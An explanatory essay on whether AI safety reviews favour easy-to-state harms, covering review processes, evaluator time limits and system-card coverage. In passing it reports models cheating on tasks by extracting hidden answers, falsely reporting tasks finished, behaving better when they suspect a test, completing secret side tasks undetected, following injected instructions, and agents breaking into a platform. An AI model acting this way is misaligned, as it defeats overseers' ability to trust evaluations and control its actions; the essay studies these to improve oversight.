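# Do AI safety reviews favour harms that are easy to state?

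## What makes a harm easy to state, and who reviews AI systems before release?

Pre-deployment review is the testing, reporting and decision-making done before a developer releases an advanced AI system. Developers such as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, run many of the tests themselves. They also bring in specialist firms and non-profits, and sometimes show a system to a government before launch. At OpenAI, the results go to a small internal group that advises the company's leaders on the release. OpenAI also publishes a version of the results in a system card, the report that a developer releases with a model. The limited staff, computing power and meeting time available for this work are known as review attention. Some writers on AI risk suspect that too much of it goes to harms that are easy to describe and test, and too little to risks that are hard to put into words, including some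 that could be catastrophic.

Suppose a review committee is considering two risks. The first is that a new model will give a person with basic scientific training working instructions for a known biological weapon. The committee can ask biologists to write test questions, compare the model's answers with those of experts, and delay the release until the model reliably refuses to help. The second risk is that hospitals, banks and ministries will hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until few people have the knowledge or authority to take those decisions back. The members may well think this risk is important, but no single model would cause it, and it is hard to say what delaying a release by a month would achieve. This is a structural risk, meaning that it arises from how AI changes institutions, incentives or the balance of power rather than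 from a single act or failure.

### Legibility

The weapon risk is legible, unlike the slow transfer of decisions. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers find it obvious or understandable, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word earlier, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), to describe how governments reduce land and people to simple records that officials can read and act on.

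Dai drew the distinction to argue about which problems researchers should work on, and built into it a prediction that leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem looks unsolved. One commenter under the post doubted this. The commenter wrote that unsolved problems are already plain to see and nobody powerful is moving to halt development; the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after a scandal in which the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The objection is fair, because decision-makers can understand a harm without acting on it. "Legible" is therefore more useful if it means only that they can understand the harm.

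Dai's post does not go into what makes a problem legible, but four features probably account for most of it. One is a causal path that somebody can describe step by step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a company's written policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It divides the making of a biological weapon into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and OpenAI has test questions for all five. Another feature is a test that ends in a score. A score lets people in a meeting compare this model with the last one, or with a limit they agreed on beforehand, even if they hold different theories of the danger. (OpenAI's own criteria for choosing which risks to track include versions of both features.)

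A harm is also easier to state if people can identify a culprit, such as a terrorist, or a victim, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm. When decisions gradually shift to machines over ten years, everybody loses a little and nobody has clearly done wrong. The last feature is an owner inside the organisation, a person or team who will have to answer for the problem. OpenAI measures three types of capability at every covered release: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It calls these Tracked Categories, and they can trigger required safeguards. For each one, the company maintains a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about, and an internal group has to approve it. It is unclear which team would do the same for the slow transfer of decisions to machines.

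A harm can have some of these features and lack others, so legibility comes in degrees, as Dai notes. Election interference with AI has obvious culprits and victims. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties, calls the approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and relies more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

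A harm can become easier to state after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and contact between separate agents became a worry, one that would have sounded odd in a meeting a year earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that drew on the episode and measured this risk. In the test, an agent finds a simulated message board full of improper instructions. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra followed them in none.

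### Legibility and severity

A legible harm can be severe, and it need not be happening already. The table gives one example for each combination of legibility and severity.

| | Easy to state | Hard to state |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic** | A model helps a novice make a known biological weapon | Institutions hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit, until people cannot take them back |
| **Limited** | A shopping agent buys something that its user did not approve | Office workers who let an assistant draft everything slowly become worse at writing |

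Much review work falls in the top left cell, which holds harms that are both catastrophic and easy to state. By OpenAI's definition, a "severe harm" kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The company reserves its Tracked Categories for capabilities that could lead to harm on that scale. The framework's description of the highest level of biological capability refers to millions of deaths. A week that a reviewer spends on virology questions therefore belongs in this cell, and it does not show that reviews neglect catastrophic risks.

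A harm can also be easy to state when it is far off. OpenAI, for example, has a measurable definition of runaway self-improvement. A model would reach the top level if it produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept that up for several months. Astra did not reach even the level below. The bottom right cell, by contrast, may describe something happening in many offices today.

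### One model's path to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, passed through most of the stages that a model can go through.

Automated tests come first. The framework sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. One of Astra's tests, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory work in virology. Each question comes with several statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks all the true ones and no others. The mean score among 36 virologists was 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score that the best fifth of them reached. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct answers so that safety training doesn't hide what the model could do. It exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests of this kind. OpenAI suspects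 that two of the four have become too easy to be informative, but it still treated Astra as "High" in biology, which means that safeguards must be in place before release.

The early results in cybersecurity were more alarming. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in its Astra model, the highest level in its framework (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It slowed development, expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

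Scores of this kind are proxies, and the framework provides for "deep dives" by experts to check them. OpenAI's security specialists had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and watched without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours. OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on September 1, and by then had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

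Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully, tests the system's safeguards more than its abilities. In one of Astra's tests, an attacking program adapts to the model's replies over several turns. The model counts as safe only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

Outside evaluators repeat some of this work and add to it. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material an agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Irregular, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the older model, but had no success against fully hardened targets. Governments also take part. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research group Apollo Research both evaluated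 GPT-5.6. OpenAI also showed its launch plans to the US government and wrote that, at the government's request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners.

Outsiders have since gained more access, within limits. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on its premises as "embedded assessors". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved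 in advance. Von Arx wants the interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". Narrow access is enough for checking a danger that somebody has already named, but finding one that nobody has named probably takes looser conversation.

Review has also begun to take place during training, before the release decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while staff tightened security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training run of that kind on their most advanced models.

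### Who advises and who decides

Most of the people in this chain have no say over the release. They produce evidence, which under the *Preparedness Framework* goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group first receives a report on the model's capabilities. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, the group receives a second report, on the safeguards, and then recommends release, asks for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommends stronger ones. It can choose to consult independent experts on the evidence.

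The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It can decide without the group, which, according to the framework, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 refers readers to the same arrangement.

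The weapon risk reaches the group almost automatically, because a score above a threshold goes into a report that the group has to consider. The slow transfer of decisions has no score, so somebody would have to raise it. A member could do so under the rules, which let the group recommend longer-term changes to the leadership, but would then have to explain what the company should do about the transfer before a particular launch.

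### Three claims to keep apart

The suspicion that review favours legible harms contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that reviews give some risks more attention than others is the easiest to check, because anyone can count the tests or pages in a system card that deal with each risk. Staff hours would be a better measure, but companies seldom publish them.

Showing that some harms get more attention because they are easy to state requires further evidence. Biological weapons are easy to state as a harm, but they are also extremely dangerous, and companies have legal reasons to test for them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy rules in California and the European Union. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare risks of similar severity that differ in how easy they are to state, or follow a single risk as it becomes easier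 to state and see whether it gets more attention.

Both of those claims could be true without any harm resulting. An hour on a test that works may remove more danger than an hour of inconclusive discussion, and a parliament may be better placed to deal with structural risks than a review committee with a launch date. A commenter on Dai's post also raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that more legible harms tend to be more important. So the claim that matters most for policy, that the present division of attention leaves risk higher than necessary, depends on whether moving some hours from the well-tested harms to the others would lower the total danger.

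## How much time do reviewers have?

Where the dates are public, outside evaluators usually have between a few days and three weeks with a new model before its release. Many developers publish no dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published dates, with quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the dates for Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, gives its own dates in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), adds one more case.

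| Model | Outside evaluator | Time reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | OpenAI's system card, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
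| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week each for biology and cybersecurity | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI's system card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | METR |

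The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which miclchen also quotes, describes a window of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most types of serious risk and most testing methods. Every window in the table is shorter, though some undisclosed ones may be longer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared eight developers and recorded a longest window of three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. Those figures come from the companies' answers to a survey, and neither company named its evaluators.

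### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it on February 5, 2026. It tested only whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. It found no sabotage on its set of tasks and could compare the model's behaviour with that of two earlier Claude models. The institute noted that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and had tested no other route to harm.

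The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) spent its week on cybersecurity running hundreds of hacking challenges and having the model help specialists with real tasks. In the process, it found several unknown vulnerabilities in existing software. A week is long enough to learn something important if most of the challenges are ready when it begins.

Apollo Research received an early version of the model on Saturday, January 24, and another on Monday, January 26. Preliminary tests found no flagrant misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended, but the model often said that it might be in a test. A model may behave better when it treats a situation as a test, so Apollo could learn little from its good behaviour. Apollo expected that designing experiments to get round this would take significant time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment.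 In the system card, Apollo asks readers not to treat the testing as evidence either way. Anthropic had carried out a long alignment assessment of its own, and released the model ten days after Apollo received the second version.

Apollo's finding also appears to conflict with the UK institute's. The institute saw the model mention being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for its predecessors. Both findings may be right, since the two groups used different scenarios and perhaps different versions of the model. Explaining the difference would have required a separate research project.

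Anthropic's own staff were also short of time. They used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, and Anthropic warned that teams under time pressure may accept code changes they do not fully understand. They skipped three of the 40 hacking challenges in a public test, citing infrastructure and timing. The slower biology tests, in which specialists work with the model for days, had to use an earlier version. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage five days after the launch, and METR (2026) published an outside review of that report in March.

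### Ready-made tests and new questions

An evaluator with an existing test only has to run it and compare the score with those of earlier models. A new question takes longer, because somebody must decide what would count as an answer, build the scenarios and fix the ones that don't work. Charnock and colleagues say the main benefit of giving evaluators more time is that they can design tests for the particular model, debug them and rerun them. They also list drawbacks for developers, who have to assign staff to the evaluation and may have to move a release date.

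METR had the same difficulty in June 2026. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model did too well for the tasks to establish an upper bound, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. It relied instead on the general trend in AI capabilities and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

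METR assessed GPT-5 for the risk that models would sabotage the AI company that made them. Three months later, METR left this risk out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, except for tampering with evidence. METR said that deciding which kinds of sabotage to include had become harder, and that a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with OpenAI. This is a small but direct example of an evaluator setting a risk aside partly because it was hard to define.

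The Apollo case is weaker evidence of that kind, because Apollo could state its problem clearly and other researchers had already measured it, but Apollo lacked a suitable experiment. A test that takes too long to build for one release can also be ready for the next if somebody funds the work in between. Short review windows are therefore the biggest obstacle to answering questions that no one is working on between releases.

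### From months to days

Complaints about short testing periods go back at least to April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, by contrast, was tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests.

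METR had more than a few days to work on o3, the model at the centre of the report. OpenAI's system card gives the length of that work as 15 days, while METR wrote of "only three weeks". The two figures agree if the 15 were working days.

OpenAI's reply is convincing for existing tests, because a program can run thousands of them overnight. Automation has since begun to help with exploration too. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had 20 AI agents investigate the model in parallel, then had another model use their findings to propose 20 new lines of inquiry, and repeated this about 50 times. The agents found, for example, that the model sometimes gave instructions for making illegal drugs when a request used molecular formulas. Anthropic expects to use the method for "identifying narrow behavioral issues", which falls well short of deciding which dangers to test for.

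By July 2026, according to Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some evaluators said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The published testing periods show no steady decline. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and ten business days with two Claude models in September 2026. But Axios's sources may work for groups whose testing periods aren't published. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short testing periods and limited access to companies letting evaluators in voluntarily, so that "you have to stay on their good side".

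### What a day of access is worth

Reviewers can have very little usable time, even when they have a model for several days. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max begins on November 4, 2025, when METR received an early version of the model. It received a later version on November 7, and OpenAI confirmed on November 11 that this was the final one. On November 12, METR learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Everything in the published report dates from after the bug warning, except for some clearly marked results on the early version.

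Computing power sets another limit. Evaluators told Axios that several of them often have to share one access point with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a large test. More time does not necessarily remove the cap. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's evaluators had more than five weeks but still worked under one. The amount of computing also varies widely. CAISI's cybersecurity work on Opus 4.6 used tens of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million for each attempt at a single task, although it saw only modest gains beyond five million.

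Some experiments are too large for outsiders to run. OpenAI itself tested how dangerous its freely downloadable gpt-oss models could become if a malicious user retrained them, then asked outside assessors to review the methods and results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat such work. The assessors' comments changed the final procedure.

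Good test material can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it, his team would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

Reviewers are also limited by their depth of access, meaning how much of the model and the company they can see. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning to remove passages where it suspected a test. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Evaluators who can only send a model prompts and read its answers cannot run this experiment. Apollo's trouble with Opus 4.6 therefore probably came from limited access as well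 as limited time, and another month of ordinary access might have left it with the same doubt.

Even generous access before a release leaves some questions open. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. METR (2026) found the model's openly bad behaviour mildly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. But if later models behaved better, METR would need to know whether they had improved or had learned to evade the company's monitoring. It wrote that traditional testing before release cannot settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to internal systems.

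Such access began to widen in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. METR's preliminary findings on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated September 23, were based on ordinary access and some information from the company. When METR (2026) published them in November, it referred readers to a newer assessment based on "much more internal information". METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists periodic assessments, which METR now conducts without waiting for a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access as well, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company's agreements with its four embedded assessors fall short of that. Wider access also gives evaluators more material to examine,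 and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding them may achieve little if they have too few resources.

### Staff hours

The scarcest resource may be the attention of people who can interpret the results. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half its attempts, measuring length by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. More computing power would have produced more such runs for people to judge.

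As of December 2026, no developer appears to publish how many hours its reviewers spend on each type of risk. The Opus 4.6 system card, which is more than 200 pages long, gives only partial figures. In one biology trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology each had up to 20 hours to plan a new piece of laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without. The participants therefore spent at most 400 hours in total, but the card omits how long reviewers took to design the trial or grade the plans. For the UK institute's sabotage tests, it gives the number of working days but not the number of people. Counts of tests and pages are a rough substitute for hours, because the work behind a single page may range from an afternoon to 400 hours of specialists' time.

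## Which harms do published tests and reports cover?

Public benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that anyone can use to compare models, contain very little about catastrophic risks, but Anthropic and OpenAI fill most of the safety pages in their system cards with dangers that could become catastrophic. Structural risks hardly appear in either, though the researchers who counted the tests and reports were mostly looking for other things.

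### Public benchmarks

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the European Union's code of practice. The code lists model characteristics that can lead to serious risks. Thirteen are capabilities, such as offensive hacking or evading human oversight. Nine are propensities, meaning things a model tends to do, such as making up facts or discriminating against a group of people. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model sort them by the characteristics they test. They checked the model's sorting against a sample of 597 questions labelled by human experts.

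On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark tested the tendency to hallucinate, that is, to present false information as fact. Another 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. The other 20 characteristics had to share the remaining 7%, and several had no questions at all, including evading human oversight, self-replication and developing AI without human help. (The percentages leave out questions with no bearing on the code, so they are not shares of all 194,955.)

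These results depend heavily on which benchmarks the researchers picked. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test for social bias, supplied 89% of the questions (115,700 and 58,492 respectively). The rest came from two tests of reasoning and common sense, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, and 790 questions designed to tempt a model into saying something false. Exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry don't test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

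To choose their six benchmarks, Prandi and colleagues read the public documents of five large developers, found 23 benchmarks in common use, and dropped those that only measure skill in coding or mathematics. MMLU was the only benchmark that all five developers used. The 23 also included tests from SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology questions that OpenAI gave to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio's tests, but Prandi and colleagues left them out of the final six. Their corpus therefore lacks the kind of test that developers rely on when they worry about mass casualties. Some of those tests are probably unsuitable for a public benchmark, because a good set of questions about making a weapon is itself somewhat dangerous.

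Bias questions make up 30% of the corpus, but only 7% was left for categories other than hallucination and unreliability. The language model seems to have sorted many bias questions under those two headings, so the exact percentages also depend on where it drew the line between categories. The zeros are more believable, because the six benchmarks were not meant to test for self-replication.

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough evidence that a developer has assessed the risks in the code. That conclusion holds up, and it matters most to people who have no other evidence. A customer or small regulator who compares models by their public scores will learn a lot about the models' tendency to make up facts, but almost nothing about whether they can get around the people supervising them. The study gives no reason to think that developers themselves fail to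 assess that ability.

### What developers report about social harms

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied less dramatic harms, most of which can arise from the ordinary making and use of a model. They looked for information on seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
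- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The researchers found 186 reports that developers had published along with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent studies and leaderboards. They found the models through public lists, such as the one kept by SaferAI, a non-profit that also scores companies' safety policies. In September 2025, they interviewed ten people from organisations that build models.

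The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on every topic. A report got 0 if it had nothing on the topic and 1 for a vague remark, such as that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to make sense of the result. The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, so a badly designed test could still get a 3 if the developer described it fully.

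Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for independent evaluations, and the gap appeared on all seven topics. The method probably explains part of the gap. A developer's report scored 0 on every topic it left out, but the researchers found independent studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias probably lost no points for ignoring carbon emissions. They also kept only independent studies that were peer-reviewed. The 0.77 figure is itself unclear, because Reuel and colleagues give the same number as the average for academic developers at release. That was the highest average of any sector, and industry averaged 0.56, so the overall average must cover a different set of reports or weight them differently.

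Comparing topics avoids most of these problems. Developers and outsiders covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic. One interviewee from a company said that, once the cultural background is fixed, sensitive content is "easier to formulate and crystallize and measure" than the other topics, which are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". This is direct testimony, though from one person, that a harm can get more attention because it is easy to state.

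Another interviewee's explanation was that companies worry about their reputation, and that offensive output already has a place "in the corporate risk management model", which is less true of bias or unequal performance. The two explanations overlap, because someone at the company is probably responsible for any harm that has a place in that model. A third interviewee said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

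The working conditions of data labellers and moderators appeared in only 8% of developers' reports. Reuel and colleagues attribute much of this gap to a lack of reliable methods, as they do for privacy. Outsiders can do little to fill it, because only the developer knows how many people it hired, where they live and what they had to read. In a short paragraph in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe conditions, but it reports no figures. That paragraph would probably score 1 on the researchers' scale.

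Environmental costs do not fit the same explanation. Developers can measure their electricity use, and several used to publish fairly detailed estimates of their emissions. Emissions depend on where the data centres are, which some computing providers won't reveal, but the earlier reports show that developers can still make estimates. Companies can leave a harm out of their reports, even if it is easy to measure, because the results would embarrass them. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies keep quiet to avoid looking bad. Another said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate.

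The table shows average scores for reports that developers published with their models, in a selection of quarters.

| Quarter (number of models) | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 (4) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Q3 2023 (12) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q3 2024 (22) | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Q2 2025 (22) | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
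| Q3 2025 (11) | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Reuel and colleagues describe a decline in reporting, especially on environmental costs and bias. The decline is fairly clear for environmental costs, despite a partial recovery in 2024, but much less clear for bias, because the bias score more than tripled in the last quarter they covered. The mix of developers also changes each quarter, and a few careful ones can raise the average. Comparisons within a single company are better evidence. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic, although Google still had the highest overall average, 1.30, among the 16 developers whose scores they compared.

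### The contents of two system cards

Neither study covers developers' tests for catastrophic risks. Prandi and colleagues had no such tests in their corpus. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research because those groups work on matters such as biosecurity. System cards do describe these tests, and their tables of contents show how many pages the tests take up.

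The next table covers two cards from September 2026. Anthropic's is for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, and OpenAI's is for GPT-6 Astra. A section's length is the number of pages from its starting page to the next section's starting page. Each section counts once, under the harm named in its heading. The count leaves out introductions, general descriptions of the review process, tests of ordinary usefulness and appendices. For Astra, the count stops at page 71, where the chapter on OpenAI's Tracked Categories begins.

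| Type of harm | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (pages) | GPT-6 Astra, up to page 71 (pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour and the ability to hide it | 51 | 51 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 16 | Later chapter |
| Cyberattacks | 14 | Later chapter |
| Automation of AI research | 9 | Later chapter |
| Misuse or hijacking of agents | 13 | 2 |
| Harmful requests, young users and health | 11 | 10 |
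| Bias, political balance and elections | 7 | 0 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 1 |
| Welfare of the model itself | 27 | 0 |
| Structural risks | 0 | 0 |

In Anthropic's card, the first four rows account for 90 of the 149 pages counted, or about 60%. This overstates the space given to catastrophic risks, because the pages on misaligned behaviour include minor faults, such as falsely reporting that a task is finished. Weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research alone take up 39 pages, or 26%. OpenAI gives 51 of its first 64 counted pages to misaligned behaviour and whether people can detect it, in addition to its chapter on biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

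The cards' emphasis is nearly the reverse of what Prandi and colleagues found in public benchmarks. Hallucination dominated the benchmarks but takes up about one page in each card. No benchmark questions covered evading oversight, but Anthropic spends eight pages on abilities that could help a model get past its safeguards. Its tests measured, for instance, whether Mythos 5.1 could finish a secret side task undetected and whether it could control what appears in its written reasoning. At both tasks, it was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

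The table of contents in Anthropic's card has no entry for energy use or emissions. OpenAI's has none before page 71, and no heading on bias in those pages either. This fits the decline that Reuel and colleagues described, though headings are a crude guide to what a card covers, and bias may come up under another one.

Anthropic's 27 pages on the welfare of its model fit less well with the idea that reviews favour what is easy to state. Few subjects have less agreement about what to measure. Mythos 5.1's interview answers often included the caveat that they may be positive only because of its training. Yet Anthropic gives the subject more space than biological and chemical weapons. A company can evidently cover a hard question if it decides that the question matters. But this one example doesn't show how often that happens, and having a set of repeatable interviews and scores may have made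 welfare easier to cover.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document from August, adds more than 60 pages on the danger that a misaligned model could cause serious harm. It makes its case in numbered claims. One is that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning roughly that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The argument for that claim takes about two pages. Most of the other claims concern how likely or how harmful the listed dangers are. This fits the suspicion that naming new dangers gets less effort than measuring known ones, though it may simply be harder to write at length about whether a list of dangers is complete.

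Both companies published newer cards in November. Anthropic's has its safety chapters in the same order as in September, according to the section-by-section review in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its chapter on misaligned behaviour has new sections on particular acts, such as escaping from a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) or publishing harmful material where programmers download code. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the Tracked Categories near the front, while Astra's card left them until the tenth chapter. None of these changes adds a new type of harm to the table.

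### Pages, questions and effort

Anthropic's September card has about three pages on BBQ, the bias benchmark from which Prandi and colleagues took their 58,492 questions. A program can ask all of these questions and score the answers without anyone reading them.

For the November card, by contrast, Anthropic had people work on difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. Mowshowitz quotes some results from two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, each with 16 participants. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But they have not yet rated any report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In a count of questions, the whole exercise would be two items.

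The most important judgement in a card can also get very little space. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would lead to catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The section that updates this assessment is three pages long, compared with 27 pages on welfare.

A long section also doesn't mean that the reviewers have settled the matter. The September card has nine pages on the automation of AI research. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its internal measures for Claude Opus 5.5 did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the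 relevant threshold. He also complains about the biology tests, where the numbers keep rising and Anthropic has not made clear how high they would have to be to change its conclusion.

### Where structural risks would appear

None of the headings counted in the two cards mentions the concentration of power, dependence on AI, or the gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines. The closest are three sections in Anthropic's card, each about two pages long, on political balance, elections and covert influence campaigns. All three concern how one model answers or acts. They can show, for instance, that Claude treats the two sides of a political argument alike, but they don't cover the effect on public debate when a large part of the population asks the same assistant about politics.

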